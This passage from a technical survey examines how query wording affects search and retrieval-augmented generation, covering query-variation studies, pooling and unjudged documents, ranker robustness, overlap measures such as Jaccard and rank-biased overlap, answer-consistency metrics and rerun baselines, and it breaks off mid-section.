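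Liggett and Buckley (2001), in *The Effect of Query Choice on Information Retrieval*, examined the track's results for eight systems and 21 natural-language queries per need. One or two words could make a large difference to the results. Some queries left out a useful word, added an unhelpful one, or substituted one with a different meaning. Other changes mattered only because of how the systems processed them. They concluded that systems needed to overcome mismatches between the words in queries and documents, which is the vocabulary problem that Furnas and colleagues had measured in 1987.

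### Wording compared with system

Results from the Query Track suggested that wording could matter more than the choice of system, and Bailey and colleagues set out to measure the effects of both. They took 180 information needs from three TREC collections and wrote a backstory for each. One backstory described a city that had just adopted a zero-waste policy and a resident who wanted to know which recycling projects had succeeded elsewhere. Crowd workers read the backstories and typed the first query they would use.

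The researchers excluded 15 of the 115 workers for giving the same query for more than one need and two for pasting in nonsensical text. The other 98 supplied 7,969 usable queries, between 41 and 48 per need. Even after spelling correction, 5,046 were unique. For the recycling backstory, 44 workers produced 25 different queries. Eleven typed "successful recycling projects", six typed "what recycling projects have been successful", and one typed "council website".

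The researchers ran all the queries through two lexical ranking methods, BM25 and one that also accounts for whether query words appear together. They added results from systems that had taken part in TREC, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how strongly the scores depended on the wording, the system and the need. The table gives the partial eta-squared for each factor under four measures of ranking quality.

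| Measure | Query wording | System | Information need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| nDCG | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Q-measure | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Rank-biased precision | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Partial eta-squared compares the variation linked to one factor with the variation that none of the factors explains:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(unexplained))

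SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of how far scores spread. For average precision, the sums of squares were 158.40 for wording, 32.61 for systems and 22.05 for needs. The published results imply an unexplained sum of squares of about 131. The resulting ratio is 158.40/(158.40 + 131), or 0.55, for wording and 32.61/(32.61 + 131), or 0.20, for systems.

Each value has a different denominator, so the three are not shares of the same total, and in the nDCG row they add up to 1.03. The 0.55 means that wording accounts for 55% of the variation left after removing the effects of system and need.

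The large number of queries also inflated the score for wording in this calculation. The analysis used 4,977 degrees of freedom for wording, compared with 147 for systems and 179 for needs, and a factor with thousands of categories fits some of the variation by chance. The published figures imply that wording would have scored about 0.21 for average precision even if it had no effect. A standard correction for this lowers the score for wording from 0.55 to about 0.43 and the score for systems from 0.20 to 0.19, so wording still has more than twice the effect of systems.

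Bailey and colleagues give two caveats. They didn't know which query each TREC system had used, so they treated all the systems as if they had used the same one. Some of the variation they attributed to systems may have come from wording, in which case wording had a larger effect than they estimated. They also lacked judgments for many of the documents that the workers' queries retrieved, and they counted those documents as irrelevant. This could have made some wordings look worse than they were and exaggerated the differences between them.

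### Unjudged documents

A good rewording can score badly when it retrieves documents that were never judged. In an invented example, the official query for a need retrieves ten documents, all of them judged, and six are relevant. A reworded query also retrieves ten, of which four were judged relevant, two were judged irrelevant, and four were never judged because they weren't in the pool. The usual scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, so the official query gets 0.6 and the rewording gets 0.4. If all four unjudged documents are relevant, the rewording should get 0.8 and is the better query.

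The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores, here 0.4, is called the residual. In the 2015 study, Bailey and colleagues computed residuals for rank-biased precision, a measure that gives steadily less weight to lower-ranked documents. On one collection the average was 0.153 for the workers' queries and 0.038 for the TREC systems. On another it was 0.235 and 0.059. For the 70 needs from a question-answering collection, residuals averaged around 0.5, and the paper says that the researchers left these needs out of the analysis of variance. (Its 179 degrees of freedom for needs would fit all 180, so it is unclear whether they did.)

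In *Pooled Evaluation Over Query Variations*, Moffat, Scholer and colleagues (2015) used the same workers' queries to test whether different users widen a pool as much as different systems do. For 60 needs, they compared the top 20 documents from each of 78 TREC entries with the top 20 that BM25 retrieved for each worker's query.

| Source of the pool | Documents per need | Share unjudged |
|---|---|---|
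| 78 TREC entries | 216 | 14.7% |
| About 44 users, all with BM25 | 241 | 43.9% |
| Both together | 395 | 35.2% |

Forty-four people using one search method retrieved slightly more documents than 78 entries from TREC. The two pools' sizes add up to 457 documents, but the combined pool held 395, so only about 62 documents appeared in both. The users' results also had a higher share of unjudged documents, which is less surprising because TREC's judges had worked from pools that systems supplied.

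The users' pool also grew faster. With n contributors and the top d documents from each, the number of documents to judge was roughly d × n^0.5 for systems and d × n^0.7 for users. Going from one contributor to 16 would multiply the judging by about four for systems and about seven for users. These fits are loose, but they explain why collections with many wordings are rare. *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations* (Moffat, 2016) found that systems and wordings enlarge the pool independently, so the judging compounds when a collection uses many of both.

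Moffat and colleagues concluded that researchers can't simply add user queries to a finished collection, because too many of the documents those queries retrieve will be unjudged. The group therefore built a new collection, *UQV100* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2016), for which 263 crowd workers wrote 10,835 queries in response to 100 backstories. After correction with Bing's spelling service, 5,764 distinct queries remained, or about 58 per backstory. Workers produced 53 variants for a backstory about a fishing holiday in Maryland, and the most common, "maryland fishing license", came up only 14 times.

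TREC already had relevance judgments for these needs, but they didn't cover enough of the documents that the workers' queries retrieved. With those judgments, more than half of the queries had residuals above 0.5, so their scores were very uncertain. The researchers paid other crowd workers to judge the top ten documents that BM25 retrieved for every query, and then a further 5,501 documents that contributed most to the remaining uncertainty. In total, 179 people judged 27,396 documents, most of which were judged three times.

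The new judgments greatly reduced the residuals for the workers' queries but fitted the original TREC systems much worse than the old judgments had, because only one system had supplied the documents. A later version pooled results from five systems to address this. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2017), in *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations*, report that it has 55,587 judgments for the same 100 needs, about twice as many as before.

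The problem has not gone away: missing judgments also complicated the comparison of human and machine-written queries by Ma and colleagues.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade every document that a new wording retrieves, and it costs much less than human assessors. Alaofi and colleagues had about 7,000 query variants for 129 needs, far too many to pool and judge by hand, so they used GPT-4o to grade about 146,000 pairs of queries and passages. NIST's assessors had judged only about 13,000 of those pairs.

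Complete coverage removes the automatic penalty for retrieving something new, but the grades can still be wrong, even when people assign them. Agreement was low among the crowd workers who judged documents for UQV100, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreement may do little harm when the aim is to compare systems. NIST points out that differences between judges matter only if they change the systems' relative scores, and Ellen Voorhees found that comparisons on two TREC collections were reasonably stable regardless of who did the judging.

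Errors in a model's relevance judgments matter more when comparing wordings than when comparing systems. If the model rates passages containing the word "nausea" too highly, every system that runs the same "nausea" query can benefit, so part of the error cancels out. In a comparison between "nausea" and "queasy", the same error favours "nausea" and looks like a real effect of wording. The backstories that Alaofi and colleagues used to stop GPT-4o favouring the original query's passages may not remove this risk entirely, because the model could still favour passages that share words with the backstory.

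Checking the model against human judgments is also limited, because those judgments mostly cover passages that systems retrieved for the original wording. The model could agree with people on those passages and still make more mistakes on passages retrieved only for the child's or the voice searcher's wording, where researchers need it most.

### Which rewordings hurt which rankers

The workers in these studies could write any query that suited the backstory, so their queries differed in meaning as well as form. Some of the measured effect of "wording" therefore comes from people asking different questions. Penha and colleagues tested only changes that are supposed to keep the meaning. They applied the ten automatic methods described earlier to 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track and 200 questions from ANTIQUE, a collection of questions that need more than a short factual answer.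 They then ran the resulting queries through seven rankers and scored the results.

Two of the rankers, BM25 and RM3, were lexical. RM3 adds words from the first results to the query. The other five were neural rerankers, which re-sorted BM25's top 100 documents. The table shows nDCG@10 on the TREC queries for BM25 and the two strongest rerankers, which are based on the language models BERT and T5.

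| Change to the query | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.495 |
| One letter replaced at random | 0.231 | 0.328 | 0.396 |
| One word replaced by a near-synonym | 0.353 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| Small words such as "is" and "of" removed | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.687 |
| Question shortened to a title by a model | 0.422 | 0.536 | 0.571 |
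| Two words swapped | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.697 |

Typing errors lowered nDCG@10 the most, by an average of 0.25 across all seven rankers, compared with 0.08 for paraphrasing, 0.05 for turning questions into keywords and less than 0.01 for changing the word order. On ANTIQUE the order was similar but the drops were smaller, at 0.08 for typing errors and 0.03 for paraphrasing. Penha and colleagues suggest the drops were smaller because ANTIQUE's questions are about twice as long, so one changed word matters less.

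Stronger rankers gave better results but were still sensitive to how a query was written. Swapping two letters lowered T5's score by 29% to 0.495, still slightly above BM25's 0.480 with the correct spelling. Changing a question into keywords lowered the scores of rerankers based on language models more than those of BM25 and RM3. On ANTIQUE, removing small, common words barely changed BM25's score but lowered BERT's by about 9%. BM25 gives these words very little weight, whereas BERT was trained on whole sentences.

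Penha and colleagues found that rewordings that passed their manual check caused an average drop in retrieval effectiveness of about 21% on the TREC queries and 19% on ANTIQUE. Some individual rewordings improved the results, but none of the ten methods produced a statistically significant improvement for any ranker. Unjudged documents could not explain the drops, because the share of judged documents in the top ten rose slightly, by 4.3% on the TREC queries and 0.4% on ANTIQUE.

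The rerankers worked from BM25's shortlist, so some of their losses may have come from BM25. To separate the two, the researchers ran BM25 with the original query and gave only the rerankers the new wording. The average drop shrank from about 20% to 9%, so roughly half of the original drop came from BM25's search and the rest from the rerankers.

These designs date from 2021 or earlier, and none used a dense retriever for the first search. Given Li and colleagues' results for newer dense retrievers, spelling is probably less of a problem now, particularly where a system corrects the query before searching. The effect of paraphrasing has lasted longer than the effect of misspelling.

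### What a one-query benchmark can show

Most RAG benchmarks follow the Cranfield pattern of using one wording per question and averaging the scores across questions. This is a reasonable way to compare two systems, because both are tested on the same wordings. The average can also be fairly precise even if wording has a large effect on individual questions. Suppose different wordings of a question typically move its score by 0.2 in either direction. In a benchmark of 100 questions, each with one wording picked at random from those people use, these deviations mostly cancel, and wording adds only about 0.2/√100 = 0.02 to the uncertainty of the average.

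A user who asks a single question doesn't benefit from this averaging. The wording can still shift that user's result by 0.2 either way, and adding more questions to the benchmark won't reveal this. Two systems could also have the same average even if one gave similar results for every wording and the other alternated between excellent and useless results.

Wording effects cancel out only if the wordings are a fair sample of what users type. If the people who write a benchmark always use complete, correctly spelt sentences, the average score describes performance for users who write that way, and adding more questions of the same kind won't correct this. Alaofi and colleagues found that their query variants changed how search systems ranked against each other, so a retriever that outperforms another on polished questions could do worse than it on the ones users type.

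Adding more wordings to a search benchmark would show some of the effects of rewording, but nDCG and similar measures don't change when one passage replaces another that is equally relevant. To detect those swaps, researchers have to directly compare the evidence sets and answers for different wordings.

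## How is consistency across wordings measured?

Bailey and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who worries about fake news and wants to find authoritative newspapers. One wording of the query returns the websites of *The Guardian*, *Die Zeit*, the *Financial Times* and *The Washington Post*. Another returns *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde*, *The New York Times* and *The Globe and Mail*. The two lists have no newspaper in common, but they are equally relevant, so nDCG and similar measures give them the same score.

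The difference between the lists matters to someone who found a good source last week, has forgotten the exact query and can't find it again, though it may not matter to someone who just wants a decent newspaper. If the lists go to a language model, two users with the same need also get answers that rest on different evidence. Comparing the lists directly reveals the difference without relevance judgments.

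### Jaccard overlap

The simplest comparison is Jaccard overlap, the number of documents that two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In the earlier invented example, a rewording replaced one of five passages. The two evidence sets share four passages and contain six distinct ones, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. J makes the change look larger than it is, because both the lost passage and its replacement count in the denominator. For two lists of equal length, the share of passages in common is 2J/(1 + J), which here gives 0.8, or four out of five.

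| Documents shared, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |

The conversion is exact for a single pair of lists but tends to give too high a value when applied to an average over many pairs. If the lists are identical in half the pairs and share nothing in the other half, the average J is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.67, although the lists share half their documents on average.

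Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the documents, and it treats a near-copy of a passage as a completely different document.

### Rank-biased overlap

Order matters more in a long ranking, where a change in first place affects more readers than a change in fiftieth. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing such lists, even when they are incomplete or share only some documents. For each depth d, it takes the number of documents that appear in the top d of both rankings and divides it by d. This is the agreement at that depth, A_d. RBO is a weighted average of the agreements:

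RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

The persistence p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. It is the probability that an imaginary reader, who always looks at the first result, continues from each result to the next. On average this reader looks at 1/(1 − p) results, or two when p is 0.5 and ten when p is 0.9.

Suppose one wording returns documents A, B, C and another returns B, A, D. With a persistence of 0.5, the calculation is:

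| Depth | First ranking | Second ranking | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, D | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The contributions add up to 0.333. Identical rankings would score 0.875 at this depth, because the remaining 0.125 of the weight is assigned to fourth place and below. The Jaccard overlap of the same lists is 0.5. RBO is lower mainly because the rankings have different items in first place, which carries half the weight.

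The final score depends on documents further down. If the rankings have nothing else in common, the score is 0.386, since A and B still count towards the agreement at every later depth. If they agree completely from fourth place on, the score is 0.458. Researchers usually report an estimate that assumes the agreement at the last visible depth continues, here 0.333 + 0.125 × 2/3, or 0.417.

This choice matters a lot for the short lists used in RAG. With a persistence of 0.9, the first five depths carry 41% of the weight. Two identical lists of five documents would score 0.41 if the calculation stopped there and 1 with the usual estimate. An RBO figure is hard to interpret without knowing the persistence, the depth and how the researchers handled the unseen part.

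Tied documents are another problem because software often breaks ties by document ID, which puts tied documents in the same order in both rankings and makes the rankings look more alike than they are. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found ties in 77% of the entries to a TREC web search task between 2009 and 2014. They give versions of RBO that handle ties explicitly.

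### A reference ranking for each need

Fifty wordings of one need produce fifty rankings, which form 1,225 pairs. Bailey and colleagues avoided comparing every pair by combining the rankings for each need into one reference ranking, the rank-biased centroid, and comparing each wording's ranking with it. A document in position i of a ranking earns (1 − p) × pⁱ⁻¹ points, and the centroid orders documents by their total points across the wordings.

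The persistence affects which documents rank highest. In one example, document A is first in two of four rankings, fourth in another and missing from the last. Document D is never first, but it is second three times and third once. With a persistence of 0.6, A scores 0.89 and D scores 0.86. With a persistence of 0.9, lower positions count for more, and D leads with 0.35 to A's 0.27.

The consistency score for a need is the average RBO between its centroid and the rankings for its different wordings. A system's score is the average of these scores over all needs. Each distinct wording counts once, however many people typed it, and each need has equal weight, whether it has 20 wordings or 100.

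Scores against a centroid are higher than scores between pairs, because each ranking helps to form the centroid. Two rankings with no document in common have an RBO of 0 with each other, but their centroid interleaves them, so each scores about 0.5 against it. With n such rankings, each scores about 1/n. This effect is small in Bailey and colleagues' data, where every need had at least 19 wordings, but it would be about 0.2 in a test with five paraphrases.

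They ran 5,736 distinct queries for 100 information needs, taken from the UQV100 collection, through five search systems and measured consistency using RBO with a persistence of 0.9. About a quarter of the needs had consistency scores below 0.25, and around 12% had scores above 0.5. Since RBO is an average of agreements, a score of 0.25 means a typical wording's results shared roughly a quarter of their documents with the centroid, with the top positions counting most. Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, because people who read the same backstory often asked for different things.

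The five systems' average scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.44, but their order changed from one need to another. Needs with more distinct wordings tended to have lower consistency, though the correlations were fairly weak, between −0.35 and −0.43 depending on the system.

Consistency was also only loosely related to the quality of the results. Its correlation with nDCG, which here included documents far down the ranking, was 0.62 to 0.70. Its correlation with rank-biased precision, which depends mostly on the first few documents, was only 0.25 to 0.39. RAG systems use only those first few documents, so a retriever's good relevance score is weak evidence that its evidence set would stay the same if a question were reworded.

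### Comparing answers

A program can easily tell whether two lists contain the same documents, because each document has an identifier. Answers are harder to compare because they can give the same advice in different words, or opposite advice in almost the same words. Suppose one wording of the antibiotics question gets the answer "Take the tablets with food." The table compares this with three invented answers to other wordings.

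| Other answer | Jaccard overlap of the words | Logical relation to the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets without food. | 0.67 | Contradicts it |
| Swallow each pill during a meal. | 0 | Means the same |
| Take the tablets with food and avoid milk. | 0.63 | Includes it and adds more |

Word overlap gives its highest score to the contradiction and its lowest to the answer that means the same. The standard word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can also count matching sequences of words, but they have the same weakness. Embedding similarity compares vectors, as a dense retriever does, so it can match related words such as "pill" and "tablet". However, answers containing "with food" and "without food" may also have close vectors because they are about the same subject.

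An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If it works correctly, it separates the first two answers in the table. Researchers must decide how to treat the third, because "Take the tablets with food" follows from the longer answer but not the other way round. A researcher who requires entailment in both directions would count the pair as inconsistent, while one who looks only for contradictions would count it as consistent.

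A model judge is a language model that compares two answers according to instructions. It can handle long answers and allow for differences in style, but its verdict depends on the instructions. For short answers, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* asks the judge whether two sentences are "consistent with each other". "She was born in Austria" and "She was born in Vienna" would probably pass, although only the second answers a question about the city. For the same set of long answers in that study, the average BLEU score was 8.6 out of 100 and the judge's consistency score was 62.8. Scores from different measures therefore can't be compared.

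*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic measures match people's judgments. Three small open-weight models answered 100 prompts ten times each, and 2,976 people in the United States rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning on a six-point scale. Across all the pairs, two embedding measures correlated with the human ratings (0.71 and 0.75) about as well as BLEU (0.74) and ROUGE (0.73), which count matching words.

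Half of the prompts were questions about a short story, and the other half were real requests to chatbots. On the real requests, the correlations for individual models were only 0.51 to 0.70, below all four overall figures. The overall figures are probably higher because they mix easy pairs of short answers with harder pairs of long ones. The study excluded requests for code. All ten answers to each prompt came from the same wording, so the study did not test the measures on answers to paraphrased prompts.

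A poor measure can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 appeared to vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.28. The usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, had missed many correct answers. When a language model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

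Hua and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators, who largely agreed with it, and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. For 27% of the questions the annotators checked, the answer was right under some of the 12 versions and wrong under others. These tests changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question, so they don't measure sensitivity to paraphrased questions.

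Model judges can also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, argues that researchers who use a model judge to reduce the effects of prompt wording should also measure how much the judge's own prompt affects the result. If rephrasing a judge's instructions changes its verdict, some of the measured inconsistency comes from the judge itself.

### Retriever, generator and end-to-end consistency

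If two paraphrases get different answers, the cause could be the evidence, the way the generator handled the wording, or both. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* separates these causes with three scores. Take an original question q₀ and n paraphrases, p₁ to pₙ. R(p) is the evidence set for wording p, and LLM(p, R) is the generator's answer given wording p and evidence set R.

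Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard overlap between the evidence sets for all pairs of paraphrases:

C_retriever = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ |R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|, summed over pairs with i < j

For end-to-end consistency, each paraphrase retrieves its own documents. The answers are yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(pᵢ)), and the score is their average similarity:

C_end-to-end = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

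The function sim can be any of the answer measures above. The sum includes each pair in both orders because a measure such as BLEU can give a different result when the two texts are swapped.

For generator consistency, every paraphrase gets the documents retrieved for the original question. The answers become yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(q₀)), and the formula is otherwise the same as for end-to-end consistency. Since the evidence no longer varies, any difference between the answers comes from the generator.

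The study used five paraphrases per question, which make ten pairs. If four answers agree and the fifth differs, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 0.6. If the answers split three to two, four pairs match and the score is 0.4. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean that four out of five users got the same answer.

The gap between generator and end-to-end consistency indicates how much inconsistency retrieval adds, but the three scores don't add up to a total. Retriever consistency counts shared documents, while the other two measure how similar the answers are, and a new document may not change the answer. Generator consistency also depends on the documents retrieved for the original question. If the answer is plain in those documents, a generator may seem insensitive to wording even though its answers would vary more with poorer evidence. A useful additional test would keep the original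 question and change only the documents, to isolate the effect of the evidence.

### The rerun baseline

Many AI systems give different answers when asked exactly the same question twice. A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time, but its answers can still differ. Small differences in how the hardware orders its calculations can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal candidates, and as *M-GATE* (2026) explains, one such reversal can change the rest of the response.

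Researchers therefore have to compare the similarity between answers to paraphrases with a rerun baseline, the similarity between answers from repeated runs of the same question. Suppose 70% of the answer pairs for different wordings agree. If 98% of the rerun pairs agree, rewording lowers agreement by 28 percentage points. If only 72% of the rerun pairs agree, nearly all the inconsistency would have occurred without rewording.

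*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured both kinds of variation for two small models without retrieval. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the words of two answers.

| Model | Temperature | Same prompt repeated | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.518 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.966 | 0.789 |
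| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.403 |

Answers can vary even when the same prompt is repeated, so measuring the effect of wording requires a baseline of reruns. At temperature 0.7, GPT-4o mini's answers had an average overlap of 0.440 when the prompt was reworded and 0.518 when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording therefore lowered the overlap by 0.08, compared with 0.26 at temperature 0. This smaller drop doesn't prove that wording matters less at higher temperatures, because when reruns already differ this much, rewording has less room to lower the overlap further.

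The study is small, and counting words exaggerates the variation because it counts harmless rephrasing as a difference. Many of the prompts also had no single right answer, such as one that asked for a summary of "a well-known novel" without naming it. The exact values may not apply to factual questions, but measuring consistency on those questions still requires a baseline.

Setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduces random variation, but some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, don't let users choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

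Retrieval also needs a baseline. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that common vector search methods could return the same documents every time if the collection stayed the same. They then added about 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents remained in the top 50. Those documents kept their order, so the new documents had just pushed others out.

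If the collection grows between tests of two wordings, the effect of new documents can be mistaken for an effect of wording. The test should use a fixed copy of the collection or, where that is impossible, alternate the wordings within a short time. Rerunning every wording also helps, because an awkward phrasing may produce less stable answers than the original question.

### Consistency and accuracy

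A consistency score is hard to interpret without an accuracy score, because a system can be consistent without being correct. For example, a system that always replies "I don't know" has perfect consistency. In the consistency-rewards study, a fine-tuned model had an end-to-end consistency score of 69.3 out of 100 on a set of questions that require several facts, but only 22% of its answers exactly matched the correct ones.

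For questions with one right answer, accuracy limits how inconsistent a system can be. If a system answers 90% of the questions correctly with each of two wordings, it must answer at least 80% correctly with both, so its answers agree on at least 80% of the questions. At 50% accuracy, there may be no question that it answers correctly with both wordings. If two answers to such a question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. For open-ended questions, two different answers can both be good, as with the two lists of newspapers.

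Some researchers combine quality and stability in one score. In 2016, Zuccon, Palotti and Hanbury proposed a method based on mean-variance analysis, which investors use to weigh an asset's average return against its risk. In its simplest form, the score is the average quality across wordings minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one system scores 0.6 for both wordings of a question, and another scores 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. Both average 0.6, but the second has a variance of 0.09. If the multiple is 1, the first system's combined score is 0.6 and the second's is 0.51.

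The multiple expresses how much quality someone would give up for stability, so it should depend on the use. A medical assistant might need a higher value than a brainstorming tool. But the method only detects changes in quality. The two newspaper lists are equally relevant, so the variance in quality is 0 and the system gets no penalty for returning entirely different documents.

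## How much of the change in evidence reaches the answer?

When a rewording changes the evidence set, the answer doesn't always change. In a pipeline that always retrieves once and then answers, the gap between end-to-end consistency and generator consistency roughly measures how much the change in evidence affects the answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports both scores for six sets of questions.

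The researchers split Wikipedia into passages of 512 tokens. For each wording, the dense retriever E5 passed the top five passages to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model always generated its most probable next token, so chance should have had little effect. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers to two paraphrases agreed. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

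| Question set | Document overlap (Jaccard) | Answers agree, documents vary | Answers agree, same documents | Disagreement left with the same documents | Disagreement added when documents vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 28.1 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 30.3 | 21.5 |
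| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 11.4 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 31.8 | 15.0 |

TriviaQA asks for single facts. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue have questions that combine several facts, and the last two sets called for longer answers.

On TriviaQA, the passages retrieved for two wordings overlapped by 32.5%, so the wordings shared, on average, no more than half of their five passages. Their answers still agreed 77.8% of the time, and 88.5% of the time when both wordings came with the same passages. Roughly half of the disagreement therefore depended on retrieval. In the other five sets, retrieval accounted for between 25% and 42% of the disagreement. The rest remained when the documents were identical, so it came from how the model handled the wording.

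The researchers repeated the test on five of the sets with Qwen-2.5-3B, an even smaller model from Alibaba. Retrieval added between 8.1 points of disagreement on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.0 on ELI5. On TriviaQA it added 14.5 points, slightly more than the 12.5 that remained with fixed documents. GPT-4o judged these answers, so the levels aren't directly comparable with Llama's, but both models gave substantially inconsistent answers even when the evidence stayed the same.

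Subtracting one agreement score from the other gives only an approximate split, because the difference is a net change. Suppose that 10 of 100 answer pairs disagree when the documents are the same. Letting the documents vary might make 14 of the agreeing pairs disagree and 4 of the disagreeing pairs agree. The total is then 20, so the estimated effect of retrieval is 10 points, even though retrieval changed the verdict on 18 pairs. The two causes can also interact, since a generator may handle an awkward wording when the passages are clear but fail when they are vague.

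The test sets may also be small. The accuracy scores for the original questions are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 questions per set. In one check on ELI5, raising Qwen's temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased its judged accuracy from 38% to 52%, so a gap of a few points between two rows of the table is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Paraphrasing barely changed average accuracy in the consistency-rewards study. On TriviaQA, 56.0% of Llama's answers to the original questions exactly matched the correct answer, compared with 55.0% for the paraphrases. On ELI5, the share of answers that a model judged factually correct fell from 74.0% to 71.3%. The paraphrasing model was shown the correct answers for TriviaQA, which probably helped keep accuracy steady there, but it wasn't shown any for ELI5.

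Average accuracy can stay steady even if some answers change from right to wrong, others from wrong to right, and others from one wrong answer to another.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) isolates the effect of the documents by keeping the questions fixed. Ning put 400 questions from Natural Questions to a RAG system, then enlarged its collection of web text from one part to seven and asked them again. After subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs on the same collection, the larger collection added 10.25 percentage points of disagreement in meaning, while exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.50 points. For 40 of the 400 questions, the answer was stable across repeats on each collection but differed in meaning between the two. New evidence can therefore change an answer even when the question's wording is identical, and most of the change may not show up in an accuracy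 score.

### Why different documents can support the same answer

Many facts appear in more than one document. If someone asks which river flows through Vienna, one wording might retrieve articles about Vienna and Austria, and another might retrieve articles about the Danube and Bratislava. The two sets share no articles, but any of the four could supply the answer. The model may also have learned the answer during training and give it regardless of what the passages contain. This could explain why TriviaQA had low document overlap but the highest agreement between answers.

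A missing passage is harder to replace when a question has several steps. Suppose someone asks who was mayor of the city where a certain novelist was born. The system needs a passage about the novelist and another about the city's mayors, but the question names neither the city nor the mayor. If the system searches only once, it has to find the second passage with a query that shares little with it. That passage is therefore likely to rank near the cut-off, where small changes in score matter most.

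The risk also grows with the number of passages needed. Suppose each necessary passage has an 80% chance of reaching the evidence set, independently for each passage and wording. With one necessary passage, the chance that only one of two wordings retrieves it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. With three, each wording has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of retrieving them all, and the chance that only one of the two does is 50%. Real retrieval isn't independent, because two paraphrases often succeed or fail together, but each extra passage is still one more that one wording can retrieve and the other can miss.

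The results only partly fit this explanation. Retrieval added by far the most disagreement on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several simpler ones. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also need several facts, it added about as much as on TriviaQA, although the documents in those two sets changed less. Dividing the added disagreement by the share of documents that didn't overlap gives a crude rate of transmission: 0.16 for TriviaQA, 0.17 for HotpotQA, 0.23 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.34 for MuSiQue. By this measure, a change in documents was about twice as likely to affect the answer on MuSiQue as on TriviaQA.

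MuSiQue was also hard for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave an exactly correct answer to only 8% of the original questions. A model that is mostly guessing will often give inconsistent answers, so this difficulty probably explains some of the inconsistency on MuSiQue.

### Losses with and without retrieval

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, measured accuracy on a much larger scale. They combined two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, with nine open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took 5,000 queries from each of four question sets and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also damaged the grammar, either by adding typing errors or by machine-translating the queries into Afrikaans and back. The models received the top five retrieved passages.

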